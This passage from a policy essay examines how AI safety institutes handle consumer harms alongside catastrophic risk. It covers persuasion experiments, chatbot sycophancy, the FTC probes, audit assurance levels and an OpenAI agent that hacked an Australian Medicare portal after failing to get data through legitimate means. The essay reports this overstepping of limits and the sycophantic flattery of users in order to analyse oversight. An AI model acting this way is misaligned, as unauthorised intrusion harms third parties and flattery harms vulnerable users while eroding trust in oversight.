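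The average effects are better established than that last figure, which rests on a one-sided test (p = 0.025). Six points of reported sadness is also far from addiction. The sample represented the general population and researchers monitored participants' welfare, so we can learn little from the trial about lonely teenagers who use companion apps. Still, attachment was strongest with moderately warm versions, and typical models released in 2025 were already more than halfway to that level. Developers who train models on people's ratings of single conversations will tend to overestimate how much people like a warm model after a month.

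The institute's persuasion research is even larger. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Telling a model to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to persuade. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Extra training made a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, so a propagandist would not need a frontier model. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so a bank that trains its agent to sell mortgages might make it less accurate too.

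It is unclear how much of this would happen outside an experiment, where people can close the window. But *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on behaviour as well as opinion, which makes the risk harder to dismiss.

UK AISI justifies the work partly on security grounds. Its research agenda gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that advanced models make worse, and that a government body is well placed to reduce. The institute argues that large-scale manipulation could cause social instability, and that people with an emotional bond to a chatbot are easier to manipulate. In a separate study of deception, it links the ability to manipulate people to loss of control over AI. Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, adds that a model rewarded in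 training for pleasing people today may harm them later.

The security argument is fairly strong for studying persuasion but rather stretched for loneliness. The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted*, which lists emotional dependence beside fraud, financial instability and overreliance on AI in critical systems, gives a plainer reason: the harm is serious, the institute thinks it can measure it, and the research might not happen without public money. That reason is good, but it applies equally well to bias in a widely used hiring model. A security institute can clearly study everyday harms well, but what ministers will tolerate influences which ones it studies more than its published criteria do.

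### When one dispute damages both programmes

The persuasion experiments come close to bias, which ministers removed from the institute's remit. Hackenburg and colleagues chose a politically balanced set of issues and measured how far opinions moved, without judging which opinions were right. But they also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims, which required deciding what was true. A politician who disliked those decisions could accuse the institute of policing speech. Kyle reduced that risk by giving work on bias to other programmes.

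Catastrophic-risk work can also damage an institute's commercial assurance work. If ministers delay a model whenever the chance of catastrophe exceeds one in 2,000, nearly all their justified delays will look like false alarms. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. It stopped after some of them developed a rare paralysing illness, and the head of the national disease control agency lost his job. After a comparable AI alarm, a company that had failed a bias audit by the same institute could cite the alarm to cast doubt on the audit.

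A shared reputation can help too. Few people can judge a warning about nerve agents, but a good record on claims that many people can check, such as a chatbot's error rate, might make an institute's rarer warnings more believable. It would help if the institute gave those warnings as probabilities, so that people did not mistake a one-in-2,000 risk for a prediction that the event would happen.

An independent board can protect both programmes, but only if ministers can't remove it as easily as they removed the one at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official figures, is much safer because it was created by an Act of Parliament and reports to Parliament instead of a minister. The head of UK AISI has no such protection. In 2017 the Authority's chair publicly rebuked Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, for misusing a figure about payments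 to the EU, and kept his job.

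## What goes missing when the two jobs are kept apart?

Separate institutions avoid most of the conflicts that arise inside a combined one. But some harms to customers or bystanders start with a fault in a model's training. The people who know about the fault may have no power to correct it, and the office responsible for the victims may not hear about it for months. This has happened with chatbots that harm distressed users, with an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website and, less visibly, with fraud.

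### Chatbots and people in distress

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it because the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, which researchers call sycophancy. The company later said it had used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and users who tried the update liked it. Consumer regulators don't normally inspect training, where the fault arose, and no weapons test would include the private conversations in which the harm appeared.

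Only the developer, and no public body, could tell how many vulnerable people were using the product. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. The figure doesn't show that the chatbot caused or worsened their distress.

A month earlier, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, had ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they measured and limited the effects of companion chatbots on children. The FTC could compel the companies to answer, but it could learn only what they had chosen to measure.

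Enforcement came a year later, on 14 October 2026, when the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Eight states sued OpenAI the same day. Their main allegation is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They also allege that OpenAI tried to make users dependent, citing sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence.

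A law against misleading customers is better suited to policing advertising than training. OpenAI could answer much of the complaint by promising less, without changing its models. The FTC went further in 2021, when it made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face-recognition software it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. To win a similar order over sycophancy, the FTC would probably have to show which part of the training caused the harm. UK AISI's trial of warm and cold chatbots is the right kind of evidence, but it used an open model, so it can't show what ChatGPT did.

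The FTC may get some help from METR, which tests for catastrophic risk. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) relays a CBS report that the agency plans to ask METR for information. The FTC's chair also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, so one official now deals with both consumer and catastrophic risk. That connection could end with the next appointment. Developers may also tell METR less if they expect its notes to be used in a lawsuit.

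Companion apps add another problem, because their operators may be unable to fix the product. California's SB 243 requires the operator of a companion chatbot to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, points out that people can sue under this law without waiting for a regulator. But an operator that rents its model from a developer can only add a filter or display a crisis line. From July 2027, operators must also report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they refer users to crisis services. Officials there may notice a sudden rise in referrals, but they won't be able to tell from a count which model, or which change to it, was responsible.

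### Ninety-two days in Australia

On 19 June 2026 OpenAI was running an agent internally, without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails that a minister released to parliament.

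| Date | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | – |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 9 |

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The email described a "security vulnerability", so the agency's staff spent several days checking that the vulnerability existed, as they would with any such tip. They were right to check, but the email also reported that an AI agent had broken into a government computer, and the institute set up to understand such behaviour had no automatic way of hearing about it.

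The government's own delay was embarrassing, but it accounts for only nine of the 92 days. A strict reporting duty like the EU's, which sets a 15-day limit for first reports, would have brought the news two weeks earlier if the clock had started on 12 August. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that. OpenAI found the break-in by reviewing billions of past test and training runs, and only closer monitoring of agents while they work could have found it much sooner.

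It is also hard to say whose job this was. Services Australia had not bought or deployed the agent, so it had no contract to rely on. The agent was not on the market, so a product test would not have covered it. A test of dangerous capabilities might have shown that the model could hack a website, but not that OpenAI had let it act freely on a real one.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), brought the relevant bodies together afterwards, including the AI Safety Institute, the cyber security agencies and Services Australia. It also considers whether the government is ready for AI risks more broadly. Ministers accepted all 18 recommendations. The recommendation on reporting is weaker than the headlines suggested, because it would only have the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety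 reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Firmer rules may follow, since the government plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and legislation could start in 2027.

### Fraud that everyone owns

Several public bodies already treat fraud as part of their remit, so the gaps there are different. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with convincing fakes of senior colleagues. In Britain such a case could involve the police, the Home Office, the FCA and UK AISI's team on criminal misuse.

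The bank, the developer and the victim would each have only part of the evidence. The bank can see the payment but not how the criminal persuaded the victim. The developer may have a record of the criminal's requests but doesn't know whether anyone paid. If the criminal used a downloaded model, there may be no such record. The victim often can't tell that AI was involved.

British banks bear most of the cost of bank-transfer fraud. Since October 2024 they have had to reimburse most people tricked into making a transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. This gives banks a strong reason to stop suspicious payments. An AI developer whose model was used to write the fraudster's script or clone a voice pays nothing under the scheme.

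Shared ownership also leads to duplicated tests. UK AISI may test whether a model will help a fraudster, the international network has tested agents on fraud, and a bank may pay to test whether criminals can trick its own agent. Some repetition is useful, because a result is more convincing when two testers reach it independently. But a bank wastes money when it pays for a test that the developer has already commissioned and kept private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators usually work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and that sometimes even the evaluator's name is secret. More fraud tests would still not show how many frauds succeed. To find that out, somebody would have to match developers' records of banned accounts with banks' records of stolen money.

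### Could smaller harms add up to an existential risk?

None of these harms came close to threatening humanity. The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that it may still be a mistake to keep such harms apart from existential risk. The usual scenario, which Kasirzadeh calls "decisive", is a single abrupt disaster caused by a superintelligent system. The "accumulative" alternative has four steps:

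1. Many AI systems each do limited damage, for example through manipulation, insecure devices or lost jobs.
2. The damage spreads through economic, political and military systems that depend on one another.
3. The disruptions reinforce each other, and institutions gradually lose the ability to recover.
4. A shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse that nobody can reverse.

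Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which surveillance, unemployment and fake media have already destroyed most public trust. A cyberattack then cuts power across three continents, markets crash and regional conflicts grow into wars.

The strongest objection is that societies recover. Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly but not that they are irreversible, since most economies were growing again within two years. Harms also provoke countermeasures, such as the lawsuits against OpenAI and Australia's planned law. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers don't yet know how these feedbacks interact or what would give early warning of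 a collapse. In addition, the imagined trigger is a huge cyberattack, which catastrophic-risk testers already look for.

The existential conclusion is therefore speculative, but a more modest version of the argument is persuasive. Suppose five essential services all use AI, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, all five will fail together on one day in ten billion. If all five use the same model and the fault is in the model, they could fail together on one day in 100. Five regulators who each watched one service would see a 1% failure rate in both cases.

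Kasirzadeh wants oversight bodies in each sector to share data and look for risks to the whole system, much as financial regulators do, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. That makes sense even for someone who doubts that accumulated harms could end civilisation.

### Getting information across

A legal right to request information, which national authorities in the EU have, helps only officials who know what to ask for. Australia's institute could not have requested a report on a break-in it had never heard of. When an incident occurs, the developer or the first agency to hear of it should be required to notify the others. According to Curi, the Super Intelligence Force has announced an industry-wide mandate of this kind in the United States, requiring companies to notify and remedy incidents immediately.

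A common report form would make such a duty more useful. In 2025 the OECD published a framework with 29 criteria for describing AI incidents. If OpenAI's email had contained a box marked "an AI system acted without authorisation", even a junior member of staff could have known to forward it. A shared reference number would also help organisations tell when they are discussing the same incident, as the numbers security researchers have given software flaws since 1999 do for those flaws. The form should include failed attempts, because otherwise it would omit the agent's attempt to break into the Institute of Health and Welfare.

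Staff exchanges are cheap and could work well for sharing knowledge that people rarely write down. A bank supervisor who spent six months at UK AISI would learn which test results to distrust, and an AISI engineer at the FCA would learn how banks actually use AI agents. But AISI is small enough that losing even two or three engineers would affect its work.

Joint tests can help show whether the developer or the deployer is responsible for a fault. Suppose the bank's agent misstates fees in 4% of dialogues. The FCA and UK AISI could run the same dialogues with a different model in the agent, then run the original model with another bank's documents. If the failure rate falls to 1% with the new model but stays at 4% with the new documents, the developer's model is the likelier cause. Neither body could easily do this alone, because the FCA lacks the institute's access to models and the institute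 has no right to access the bank's system. The international network's joint tests have mostly compared methods between countries, but joint testing would also work between two offices in the same city.

### Private audits of frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues propose that private companies and non-profits audit frontier developers using confidential information. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction and self-harm, so a single audit could examine both a weapons risk and sycophancy. Full reports would go to the developer's board and sometimes to regulators, while the public would get a standard summary. Some of the co-authors have an interest in the proposal because they work for organisations that could sell such audits or insurance.

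The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are very uncertain estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model through the developer's interface, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Anything the company hides, and systems outside the audit |
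| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, safety cases, past incidents, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models and training data; continuous monitoring; the right to examine any decision | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself |
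| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible.

The Australian case shows how much an audit's chance of catching an incident depends on its level. An AAL-1 audit of ChatGPT would not have covered an agent that OpenAI was running internally. An AAL-2 auditor would have asked for past incidents, but OpenAI apparently had no record of the break-in for weeks. An auditor who sampled a million runs from a billion would have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of including the relevant one. Only the continuous monitoring of AAL-3 would have had a good chance of finding the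 break-in early.

#### Who would pay

Philanthropists and developers now pay for most private evaluations. Credit rating shows the danger of letting companies pay for their own evaluations. Issuers of securities have paid the rating agencies since the 1970s, and before the financial crisis an issuer could hire whichever agency would rate its securities highest. Moody's gave many mortgage securities its top rating in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them.

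The conflict could be worse in AI, because there are so few clients. Financial auditors often treat their independence as at risk when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An AI auditor with six equally large clients would get about 17% from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors may need a higher limit, or other work to make them less dependent on these clients. They list several alternative payment models without choosing one, but would require outside payment from AAL-3 upwards.

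Insurers have a strong interest in accurate audits, at least for losses they cover. But an insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion has no reason to care whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $1 trillion. Auditors working for insurers would probably concentrate on commercial harms and neglect catastrophes, which would recreate the division between the two jobs. Business customers could also pay for audits. Forty banks could fund a $600,000 audit for $15,000 each, although each would prefer to let the others pay.

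A levy on developers, with a public body choosing the auditor, looks better. The best evidence comes from an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Some factories kept choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. The others got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and had some of their readings repeated by other inspectors. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, and a pollution reading is easier to repeat than an audit of a frontier developer. Still, it shows that who hires and pays the auditor can matter a great deal.

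Such a levy would be affordable. AAL-3 audits of ten developers, at $5 million each a year, would cost $50 million a year, five times what the US government allocates to its own testing centre. Politics may be a bigger obstacle than cost. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign rating agencies to some securities, but the final law called for a study first, and issuers still choose their own agencies.

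#### Who would do the work

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, including those in government institutes. Permanent teams of ten auditors at each of ten developers would require 100 people, a large share of that total. Britain's hundreds of assurance firms can't quickly supply more auditors, because few of their staff have tested a frontier model for biological or cyber risks. A sudden legal requirement for audits could therefore lead to many shallow ones.

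The proposal would train academics, let specialist firms work as subcontractors, and create an oversight body that could inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation. All of that takes time, and the oversight body would need some of the same experts.

The shortage also makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid. Many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the developers or own shares in them. A long ban on auditing a former employer would make audits more credible but leave fewer people to do them. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees take narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who holds no direct stake in the company. That is a reasonable compromise while the field is small, provided the audit report names those employees and discloses any stake they hold in the company.
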